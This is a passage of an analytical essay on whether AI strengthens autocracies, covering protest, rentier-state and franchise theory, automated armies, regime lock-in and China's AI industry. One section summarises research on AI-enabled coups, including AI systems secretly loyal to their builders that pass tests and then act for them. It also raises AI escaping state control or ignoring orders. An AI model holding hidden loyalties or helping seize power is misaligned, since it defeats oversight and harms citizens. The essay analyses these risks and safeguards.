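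But one attempt affects the next. A failed protest leaves the police with video footage, phone records and names, which AI can search much faster than officers can. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, citizens' chance of ever succeeding would stay below 10 per cent, however often they tried. Repression can also strengthen the next attempt. In Nepal, the killings of 8 September brought larger crowds out the next day.

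Controlling the networks protected these governments less than one might expect. Nepal's social media ban set off protests, and Bangladesh's shutdowns did not keep Hasina in power. Iran also cut off the internet, but it took mass killings to end the uprising. Turning off the internet also deprives the police of much of the data they need for surveillance.

An internet shutdown disrupts citizens' AI tools more than their simpler ones. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers stops working when the connection fails, while Bitchat works without one. When mobile data became unreliable in Kenya, protesters turned to Zello, a walkie-talkie app that needs very little bandwidth. AI is therefore likely to help citizens more in the months before an uprising than during it, unless they have models that run on their own devices.

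Citizens also have to coordinate again once the ruler has gone. Nepal's protesters voted on Discord for an interim prime minister, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won 3,833 of the 7,713 votes. Nepal has nearly 19 million registered voters, and about half of its people have no internet access. In the March 2026 election, the young protesters backed an existing party, which won a majority. Young Bangladeshis formed their own party and won six of 300 seats. AI mediation may have most to offer at this stage, because people who agree that a ruler must go may agree on little else, and they can voice their disagreements more safely once he has gone.

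## Will rulers share power if they no longer depend on people's work?

Citizens have some power over a ruler even when nobody is protesting, because they run the farms and factories and pay the taxes. Many political economists see democracy as a bargain in which rulers concede rights because they need people's money, labour and peaceful cooperation. If AI did most of the work, rulers would need people less and might stop respecting those rights.

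### The vote as a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution and could not prevent it just by promising money. The elites therefore gave poorer people the vote, even though those people would use it to tax them.

In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution in some years but not in others. When they can, the elite may offer them payments, but it will stop paying once the threat has passed. The vote is worth more to them than payments because it lets the poor majority set taxes in every later year.

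Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the payments are worth 10 a year to the poor, who look 20 years ahead. The vote would secure the payments every year, so it is worth 200 to them, while a revolution, which destroys much of the country's wealth, is worth 100. If they can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, they can expect payments worth about 29 without the vote (10 now and an average of 1 a year afterwards), so they will revolt unless they get it. If they can threaten revolution in nine years out of ten, the expected payments are worth 181, and the elite can prevent a revolution without sharing power.

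A strong opposition can end up with welfare instead of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this happened in Germany. It had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, and its rulers created a welfare state while an oligarchy stayed in control. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote.

The British record fits the theory well. Riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". An economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park preceded the next extension of the vote in 1867. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product to 19 per cent between 1867 and 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in extending the vote to women.

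In this model, the poor gain power by threatening to seize the elite's property, not by refusing to work, so a ruler who had automated every job would still have reason to fear the poor. But if AI also made revolution impossible, he would have no reason to offer them welfare or the vote.

The model also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson drop this assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. The elite lose the most from democracy in very unequal countries, so they have more reason to overthrow it there. Such countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship.

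Boix (2001), in *Democracy and inequality*, adds that whether the rich accept democracy depends heavily on what they own. The rich compare the taxes they would pay under democracy with the cost of repression. A poor majority will want higher taxes where incomes are more unequal, but it has to limit them if the rich can move their money elsewhere. The owner of an oil well can't move it, so he could lose nearly everything and has more reason to resist democracy. Between 1950 and 1990, countries with incomes above $8,000 a head and no oil exports had at least an 80 per cent chance of being democracies. The chance was 30 per cent for rich countries that earned half or more of their export revenue from oil.

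AI would probably make incomes more unequal, which by Boix's reasoning is bad for democracy. AI's effect on the mobility of wealth is harder to predict, because data centres and power stations stay where they are but a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours.

### Governments that live on oil

Governments of oil-rich countries are the closest existing example of governments that don't depend on their people's work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxing its citizens. Such a government can keep taxes low and spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government.

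*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the research and concludes that oil makes autocracies last longer. No autocracy with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008. Ross also describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that tested whether taxes make people more demanding. Villagers in the "taxation" group monitored officials more closely, but those in the "windfall" group did not.

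Other researchers doubt that oil itself makes countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that other lasting differences between countries could explain why those with oil are less democratic. They followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that changes in oil income did not lead to changes in democracy.

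Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that foreign companies took most of the oil money until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Haber and Menaldo's result no longer held when they allowed for a change after 1980. Ross found the same break. Oil states and other autocracies were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but afterwards the other autocracies were almost three times as likely as the oil states.

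A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell after the peak and pro-democracy protests increased, as the bargain theory predicts. Something else that happened around the same time might explain the change. These countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil. Still, this is some of the best evidence that rulers share more power when they lose an income that doesn't depend on their citizens.

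Oil strengthened autocrats once their governments collected the money, so the effect of AI on a ruler may depend on whether he can tax it. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so in most autocracies other than China, AI could put taxpayers out of work while the profits went abroad, leaving the ruler with less money and more unhappy citizens.

### When machines do the work

The comparison with oil is central to the argument about transformative AI. This term means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, including AI that can do most human work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money or can threaten their power. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, they argue, governments and companies would invest in AI instead. Parents might still want human teachers,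 for example, but the government would no longer gain from paying for schools that train workers.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their customers supplied a similar share, that would be a sign the curse was taking hold.

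Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. They say that institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people to function. States expanded schooling and political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Governments that kept using people where AI did better would fall behind their rivals, so even leaders who disliked replacing people would feel pressure to do it.

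Acemoglu and Robinson think land reform, which rulers in South Korea and Taiwan carried out for fear of communist revolution, helped delay democracy there. But Kulveit and colleagues credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping both countries become democracies two generations later. The rulers needed educated workers, who eventually wanted a say in government. A ruler with AI could hand out land or money without having to educate anyone, so this pressure for democracy could be lost.

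These forecasts depend on AI being able to replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will be uninterrupted. If some essential jobs still needed people, those workers could have a great deal of bargaining power, even if there were few of them.

### The price of consent

AI could change a ruler's choice about whether to make concessions. A hypothetical ruler has an income of 100, of which 60 depends on citizens' work, and the citizens threaten to strike unless he makes a concession that would cost him 30. AI then raises his income to 200 and reduces the part that depends on citizens to 20.

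| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's income | 100 | 200 |
| Part that depends on citizens' work | 60 | 20 |
| Income left if he concedes | 70 | 170 |
| Income left if he refuses and they strike | 40 | 180 |
| Cost of the concession as a share of income | 30% | 15% |

Before AI, a credible threat to strike forces the ruler to concede, because refusing would leave him with 40 instead of 70. After AI, he can let the workers strike and still end up with 10 more than if he had conceded.

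But the concession now takes only 15 per cent of the ruler's income, so buying people's consent has become cheaper. He would gain so little by refusing that a small risk of revolt could change his mind. If refusing carried a 6 per cent chance of losing everything, and conceding removed that risk, he would do better to concede.

This reasoning works for cash or free health care, whose cost the ruler can fix in advance, but not for the vote, which lets citizens decide how much to take. If they voted themselves 30 per cent of his income, it would cost him 30 before AI but 60 afterwards, three times what he would lose in a strike. AI could therefore make rulers more willing to provide benefits but less willing to share power.

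Oil-rich autocrats have differed widely in how much they spend on their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000, from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

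Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people under an autocrat with advanced AI, because he could spot nearly every threat early and withdraw the benefits whenever he felt safe. They may overestimate his ability to spot threats, since AI is still poor at detecting hidden discontent. The risk that he would withdraw the benefits is the same problem of broken promises that leads the poor to insist on the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

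### Could mass unemployment bring down an autocracy?

A ruler might lose workers' support before he could do without them. In Guriev and Treisman's model, citizens judge a dictator largely by their own living standards, so mass unemployment would make him look incompetent. People in every city would also share the grievance. Surveillance seems to work worst against such widely shared grievances, as the protests in China in 2022 and in Iran in 2025 suggest.

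The danger is greatest for autocracies that base their claim to rule on economic growth. China's Communist Party has done this for decades, and many Chinese families expect their children to live better than they do. But the government could tax China's AI companies and use the money to create jobs or pay benefits. Unlike in an ordinary recession, the country could be getting richer while people lost their jobs to AI.

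Much would depend on whether unemployment rose before or after the government had substantial income from AI. If it rose before, the ruler would face angry crowds and have little money to calm them. If the income came first, he could pay people off or pay for more repression, as long as soldiers and police still obeyed him.

So far AI has displaced few workers, and governments still depend heavily on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American national income that pays for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, through many waves of automation. AI could have a different result, because earlier machines took over particular tasks and AI might eventually take over most of them. But while governments still depend on workers, the intelligence curse remains a forecast and can't explain why autocracies have lasted longer in recent decades.

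### The threat to democracies

Elected governments also depend on their citizens' taxes and labour, so AI could weaken democracies as well as strengthen autocracies. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is. Governments would also lose less by restricting civil liberties if the economy no longer needed free and productive citizens.

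Norway is the most hopeful example. It remained a democracy after finding oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each citizen. But it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and it had honest officials, working courts and a critical press well before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway is only a partial test, because its government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and the country still needs its people to work.

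Ross found mixed evidence on whether oil weakens democracies. Some studies suggest oil makes them more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but harms poorer ones with weak institutions. Within countries, windfalls tend to keep elected officials in office longer. In Brazil, when federal transfers to a town rose by 10 per cent, the corruption that auditors found rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Money that doesn't come from local taxpayers may therefore leave elections in place but make it harder for voters to remove incumbents, as often happens in democratic backsliding.

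Job losses could do more immediate harm in a weak democracy. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson cite research showing that recessions make coups significantly more likely. They give Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples of coups during economic difficulties.

The vote gives people power that doesn't depend on their work. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet elected governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. If people who lost their jobs to AI kept the vote, they could demand a share of its profits in the same way. This requires courts and officials to enforce election results even when the government would rather ignore them, and it requires the government to control the AI. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI could escape the control of democratic and authoritarian states alike.

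Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that citizens should act while they still have bargaining power. The poor in their model insist on the vote because they know their strength will not last. Workers who expect AI to replace them are in a similar position, and could threaten to strike for lasting rights, such as a legal claim to part of the income from AI. People in democracies can also vote for such rights. In a closed autocracy, people would have to win them from a ruler who could later take them back.

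## Could AI replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal limits a ruler?

A ruler who no longer needed workers would still need people to carry out his orders. Someone has to fire on a crowd, arrest an opposition leader or change a vote count, and any of these people can refuse. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, used the term "pillars of support" for the groups a ruler relies on. In a Belfer Center interview, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth said that keeping power depends entirely on the cooperation and obedience of the people in these groups.

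An official's refusal can limit a ruler as much as a soldier's. In January 2021 President Donald Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than the margin by which Trump had lost the state. Raffensperger refused. If a program had compiled the results, anyone with the right password might have been able to make it change them.

### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

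In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on the radio and forbade soldiers to follow them, and many conscripts heard him on transistor sets. The putsch collapsed within days. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) attributes its failure to conscripts who refused to obey their immediate superiors.

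One general's refusal did not stop the crackdown in Beijing in 1989. Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the 38th Army entered the city without him. A court martial later sent him to prison. On the night of 3 June, soldiers killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates thousands. China's leaders had summoned units from several parts of the country, so they did not depend on any one commander.

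In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to topple a regime, end an occupation or break away from a state. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped obeying orders on a large scale. Among campaigns that the regime repressed violently, defections multiplied the odds of success by 4.4. Leaving partial successes aside, that would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to about 53 per cent.

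The data probably overstate how much defections help, because they include defections that happened just before a campaign ended, when soldiers may have been abandoning a ruler who was already falling. Defections occurred in only about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians such as bureaucrats withdrew their support even though the security forces did not defect.

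*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) argues that *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the book that grew out of the 2008 article, misreported some results. Chenoweth and Stephan posted corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists a reply from August that calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones. The 2008 article itself found that nonviolence had no clear effect on whether security forces defected.

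That result may be partly because refusal takes several forms. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers and police more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides were more common during violent campaigns. Shirking seriously harms a ruler because it is hard to punish. A policeman can arrive late, aim high or lose a file, and his commander may never be sure that he did it on purpose.

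### Twenty units, one model

Autonomous weapons would remove a dictator's need for soldiers' consent. In 2018, Dafoe warned that such weapons, combined with lie detection, social manipulation and sensors everywhere, could shift power from the public to elites, "especially leaders", and leave democracies open to capture. He listed "robust totalitarianism" among four catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

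Copies of an AI model would probably all respond to an order in the same way, whereas soldiers differ from one another. If a ruler sends out 20 units of soldiers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing to fire, the chance that at least one refuses is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰), and its example may encourage others. If a single model with the same 10 per cent chance of refusing controls all 20 units, there is a 90 per cent chance that every unit fires and a 10 per cent chance that they all refuse.

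AI could also free rulers from the trade-off between protecting themselves from coups and keeping forces that will reliably act against crowds. A dictator who fears his officers often sets up rival forces, shuffles commanders and promotes relatives, which political scientists call coup-proofing. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect during uprisings where the ruler had used a broad set of these measures. Machines that obeyed only the ruler would protect him from both coups and uprisings.

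The nearest human equivalent to AI soldiers is a security force whose members owe their careers to the ruler. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that people are less likely to start a major nonviolent uprising against such a force, and that it is more likely to use violence if they do. This seems to conflict with Dahl's finding, perhaps because some coup-proofing makes officers devoted to the ruler while other measures only make them distrust him and one another.

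### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers also need people to fight their wars, and this has sometimes helped those people win the vote. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines why armies grew and then shrank in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, armies had to live off the land or haul their food by wagon, so an army of millions would have starved. France had 800,000 soldiers in 1812 and more than five million in the First World War, over 15 per cent of its population. Later, precision weapons let states strike from a distance with fewer people. The evidence is strong for railways but weaker for precision weapons, because the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when the two world wars are left out.

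Large armies gave ordinary men something to bargain with. *War and endogenous democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that a mass army fights well only if its conscripts are willing to make an effort, so the elite has to offer them something in return. Ingesson and colleagues tested whether conscripts got the vote, using 1,371 yearly observations of countries where some men still lacked it. Without conscription, a country had about a 1.5 per cent chance of extending the vote to more men in a given year, in war or peace. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. If those yearly chances held through a four-year war, the overall chance would be about 40 per cent with conscription and 6 per cent without it.

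Conscription did not make women more likely to get the vote, which is consistent with the vote being a reward for military service. But conscription and extensions of the vote could still have a common cause, and the study includes only 47 extensions. Conscription also did not make countries more likely to become democracies overall, or protect democracies from coups. French conscripts helped stop a coup in 1961, but Chilean conscripts took part in the coup of 1973.

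With an automated army, a ruler could fight a long war without having to offer people political rights in return for military service. That would matter most in countries whose people have not yet won those rights. History is more reassuring about countries where people already have the vote. Britain and the United States ended conscription in the 1960s and 1970s and did not take the vote away from anyone. But their governments still needed volunteers. An army without people would not, and it would have no soldiers who might refuse to help a leader cancel an election.

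### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, develops Dafoe's point furthest. Coups have always needed the help, or at least the inaction, of many people. The paper argues that AI more capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and it identifies three risk factors.

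One possibility is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In a democracy, an elected president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his instructions even when a court has ruled against him. This coup from above could begin as an ordinary programme to save money. In an autocracy, the same systems would defend the ruler against his own allies. He could gain a lot from this, since insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count.

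The second is hidden loyalty. Someone who helps build an AI system could make it secretly loyal to him. It would pass its tests, then act for him once an army or ministry relied on it. In a democracy, the culprit might be the head of an AI company, who holds no public office. In an autocracy, hidden loyalty threatens the ruler himself. He may have no independent experts to check the system, and engineers who find a problem may be afraid to report it. A ruler who buys his AI from the United States or China also has to trust a foreign supplier.

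The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. A few officials or company executives with much better AI than anyone else could gradually gather power before they openly broke the law. This would look more like democratic backsliding than a military coup. In a closed autocracy, the ruler already controls most of the means of coercion, so exclusive access would matter more in a struggle between factions.

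The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for several people to agree. AI developers would write and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, let outsiders audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest models with several institutions. Governments would set legal limits on their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

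Most of these safeguards depend on someone being able to tell the leader no. A rule that AI must refuse unlawful orders would protect an American election, but it would do little in a country where the ruler decides what is lawful. An autocrat might still welcome audits for hidden loyalties, because they would protect him from his engineers, but he would have good reason to reject sharing access, because that would weaken him.

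### Could a regime last for ever?

If AI can stop both coups and uprisings, a regime might become very hard to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan considered this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), mostly with technologies other than AI in mind. He argued that totalitarian regimes, autocracies that try to control nearly all of social life, have been vulnerable at succession because later leaders did not share the founder's convictions. The Soviet Union relaxed its terror after Joseph Stalin's death, and China changed course after Mao Zedong's. Freer and richer countries abroad also showed their people, including the leaders, that another way of life was possible.

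Caplan therefore worried most about a world government, which would have no such neighbours. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. He admitted that these numbers are guesses, but they show how much his argument depends on the absence of rival states.

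*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well as people. A state of affairs is locked in when it becomes extremely hard to reverse. An AI system could store a detailed record of a founder's wishes, keep many copies and correct any errors, whereas human successors reinterpret those wishes. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years. This assumes that people can make AGI follow the goals they give it, and that no outside power is strong enough to destroy these institutions.

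AI would help with some causes of a regime's fall much more than others:

| Cause | What AI could change | What danger would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | AI systems could keep applying his instructions | His heirs could fight over who controls the systems |
| The elite splits | AI could replace officers and search for plots | The people who run the AI could plot |
| The public revolts | Machines could repress people without soldiers' consent | Rebels could sabotage the machines or win over their operators |
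| A foreign enemy attacks | AI could improve the regime's defences | The enemy could have better AI |
| The ruler makes a disastrous decision | AI could give better advice | He could ignore it, or the AI could learn from falsified data |

To make a regime last for ever, AI would have to remove nearly every danger to it, including foreign enemies and the ruler's own mistakes. A regime with a 3 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 23 years. If AI removed two-thirds of that risk, leaving 1 per cent a year, this would rise to about 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the regime would need to keep its risk below 0.07 per cent every year. Removing only the largest dangers could therefore keep a dictatorship going for several generations, but would not make it permanent.

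### The people behind the machines

In 2026 rulers still rely on people to use force. The Iranian regime used human security forces to put down the January protests, and enough of them were willing to shoot. In the war in Ukraine, software can steer a drone over the last stretch to its target, even when jamming cuts the radio link, but a person normally chooses the target. People also build and repair the drones, charge their batteries and carry them to the front.

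A person who formally approves each decision may still be a weak check. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, the officers had little time to find a reason to refuse.

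Officials may be easier to replace than soldiers, because much of their work is reading, writing and sorting files, which doesn't require a robot. Veitch notes that the technology chief of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, wanted the company to be the "central operating system" of the American government. A ministry could replace most of the clerks who might leak a document or delay an unjust order long before an army could replace its infantry.

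Even if AI replaced these soldiers and officials, the ruler would still depend on the people who run the systems, including engineers, data-centre staff and the officials who hold the passwords. If 500 of them replaced 100,000 soldiers, the ruler could pay them well and watch them closely, but each could do him far more harm than an ordinary soldier could. The companies that supply the AI can also set limits on its use, as Anthropic's dispute with the American military over its models shows.

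AI systems might also disobey a ruler. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow its instructions in a situation unlike those in its training. Veitch, a legal theorist who expects autocracies to lose control of AI just as democracies might, points out that punishment does not work on an algorithm. He does not test this argument, but it identifies a real difference between machines and soldiers. The Chinese leadership could replace a general who refused an order and imprison him as a warning to others. If an AI ignored an order, the ruler would have to trust his engineers to explain what had gone wrong.

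## Does authoritarian rule help or hinder a country in developing AI?

A ruler who wants machines to do the work of soldiers and officials has to build them or buy them. Of the world's 92 autocracies, only China builds AI that comes close to the best, and scholars disagree about whether it does so because of its political system or in spite of it.

### Fear, money and data

Economists have long expected autocracies to be bad at invention. People invest less money and effort in a company the ruler could seize, and the ruler may distrust new technology because growth creates rich people he doesn't control. *AI-tocracy*, a paper by Beraja and colleagues that measured the effect of police AI on protest, gives the example of Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who vanished from public view for months after he angered the Communist Party. Censorship can also keep researchers away from questions that might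 get them into trouble.

China's history contains evidence for both views. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) recounts how Mao Zedong put ideology above science, persecuted scientists, and closed schools and universities during the Cultural Revolution. After 1978, Deng Xiaoping made science and technology the core of his economic plans, and the economy grew about a hundredfold in four decades. During that time, the Party kept strict control of the media, universities and speech. In 1984, the engineer Wan Runnan founded China's first private computer company, which soon made better software for typing Chinese characters than state projects did. Wan had to flee abroad after backing the 1989 protesters, but the company continued without him.

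Tim Hwang, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the case that autocracies might have the advantage. They may find it easier to collect data, they can force people to adopt a technology, and they may invest more in AI because it helps them control the population. Beraja and colleagues point to earlier successes under undemocratic governments, such as chemistry in imperial Germany and aerospace in the Soviet Union, where the regime funded the technology and gained power from it. A ruler who needs AI to stay in office also has a reason not to rob the companies that make it. But democracies pay for research too, as when the American military's research agency funded the early internet.

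### What police contracts did for companies

The second half of *AI-tocracy* tests whether police purchases made Chinese AI companies more inventive. Beraja and colleagues looked for a change in how much software face-recognition companies registered with the government after winning their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had just been above the median. They focused on these prefectures because the police there were probably buying AI for political control.

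Two years after the contract, these companies had released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies had not been pulling ahead before they won the contracts, so the police probably did not just pick the ones that were already growing fastest.

However, a company that wins a government contract soon after unrest may have good political connections, which could help all its business. The researchers therefore compared police contractors with companies whose first contract came from another government agency, also in a place with recent unrest. Both groups had government customers and whatever connections were needed to win them.

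| Comparison | All extra products | For government | For commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police contractors against companies without a contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| The same, using only unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Police contractors against other agencies' contractors | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| The same, allowing for the size of the company and contract | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

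The first three rows support the argument well, but none of the estimates in the last row is clearly different from zero. Beraja and colleagues reply that adjusting for contract size may remove part of the real effect, since a bigger contract can pay for more research. When they made the same adjustment using only unrest predicted from the weather, the advantage was again about four products, and this time it was unlikely to be due to chance.

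Police contractors also became about three times as likely to start exporting, a difference of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, according to the paper. This result is based on very few companies, because only 1 per cent of police contractors exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The estimate also gives extra weight to companies with many subsidiaries.

The contracts might have helped the winners at the expense of other companies, for example if the winners hired away the best engineers. Beraja and colleagues looked at face-recognition companies that never won a government contract but were in a place with unrest, had their headquarters near a winner's, or shared a parent company with one. They found no clear fall in the amount of software these companies released, and some released more. They call these tests "not absolutely conclusive". They studied only face recognition, so they could not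 tell whether police spending drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI.

### Video from the street

Police contracts may help companies partly because they come with data. Face-recognition software learns from many images of the same people at different angles, and street cameras record far more of these than a private company could. A company can then reuse what it learned from police video in a product for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, model the effect on commercial software, which in simplified form is:

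change in commercial products = gain from reusing police data + gain from skills learned on the job − loss from diverting staff and money to police work

Police contracts could, on balance, reduce a company's commercial output if the work took up too many engineers. To measure the effect, researchers compared contracts in prefectures with many high-resolution police cameras per person with contracts in prefectures with few. Over three years, companies with the data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, or 20.2 per cent of what they had produced before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 per cent. The two groups had followed similar paths before their contracts, and differences in funding, reputation and political connections did not explain the result.

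This is good evidence that state data can help private companies, but the extra data accounts for only part of the contractors' success. Companies with data-poor contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, so roughly three-quarters of the gain came with any police contract. Some of that may be due to data, since even a city with few cameras has some video to share. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman also warned in an earlier version of the paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), that a surveillance state's demand for AI could distort innovation and infringe civil liberties even if it promoted growth.

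Chinese companies became very good at face recognition. *AI-tocracy* reports that they took the top four places in a US government test of accuracy.

### From faces to language

Success in face recognition may be weak evidence of success with large language models, which learn mainly from text. Police video contains hardly any text, and much of the most useful text is on the public web, where developers in any country can collect it. Censorship has made the Chinese part of the web less useful, as the gap between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia suggests. Beraja and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the products they counted did not move the technological frontier far.

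Language models need enormous computing power and scarce specialists, so money matters more than police data in developing them. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion. The index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, although China produced 41 per cent of the top research papers.

Police contracts do not seem to have given Chinese companies a large advantage in language models, since the country's face-recognition companies are not leading the field. SenseTime, one of the best known, does make its own models. But *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes very different origins for some of the more prominent developers: DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan is a food-delivery company.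 The state still helped, through education rather than surveillance, since Tsinghua is a public university.

State data could become more important again if AI progress came to depend on records that only governments hold. Harari's example of compulsory DNA sequencing is more plausible for medical AI than for chatbots.

### Who is ahead

The strongest public models are American. At the end of November 2026, Gul described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

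China leads in open-weight models. CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the leading American models. According to Epoch AI, since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months.

Some comparisons make the race look closer. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, and Caixin Global gives Stanford's figure as 2.7 per cent. Models released months apart can have similar scores, so these figures are consistent with a gap of several months.

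The choice of test also matters, because a model can write answers that people like as much as a rival's and still be worse at long, difficult tasks. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models.

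The American lead doesn't show that democracy is better for developing AI. Only one of the world's 87 democracies has produced a frontier model since 2023, and only one autocracy is close behind. The United States and China both have a huge home market, plenty of capital and many engineers, which may matter more than their form of government.

### The effect of chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though it has changed the rules several times. A developer with fewer or slower chips must run fewer experiments, train smaller models or serve fewer users.

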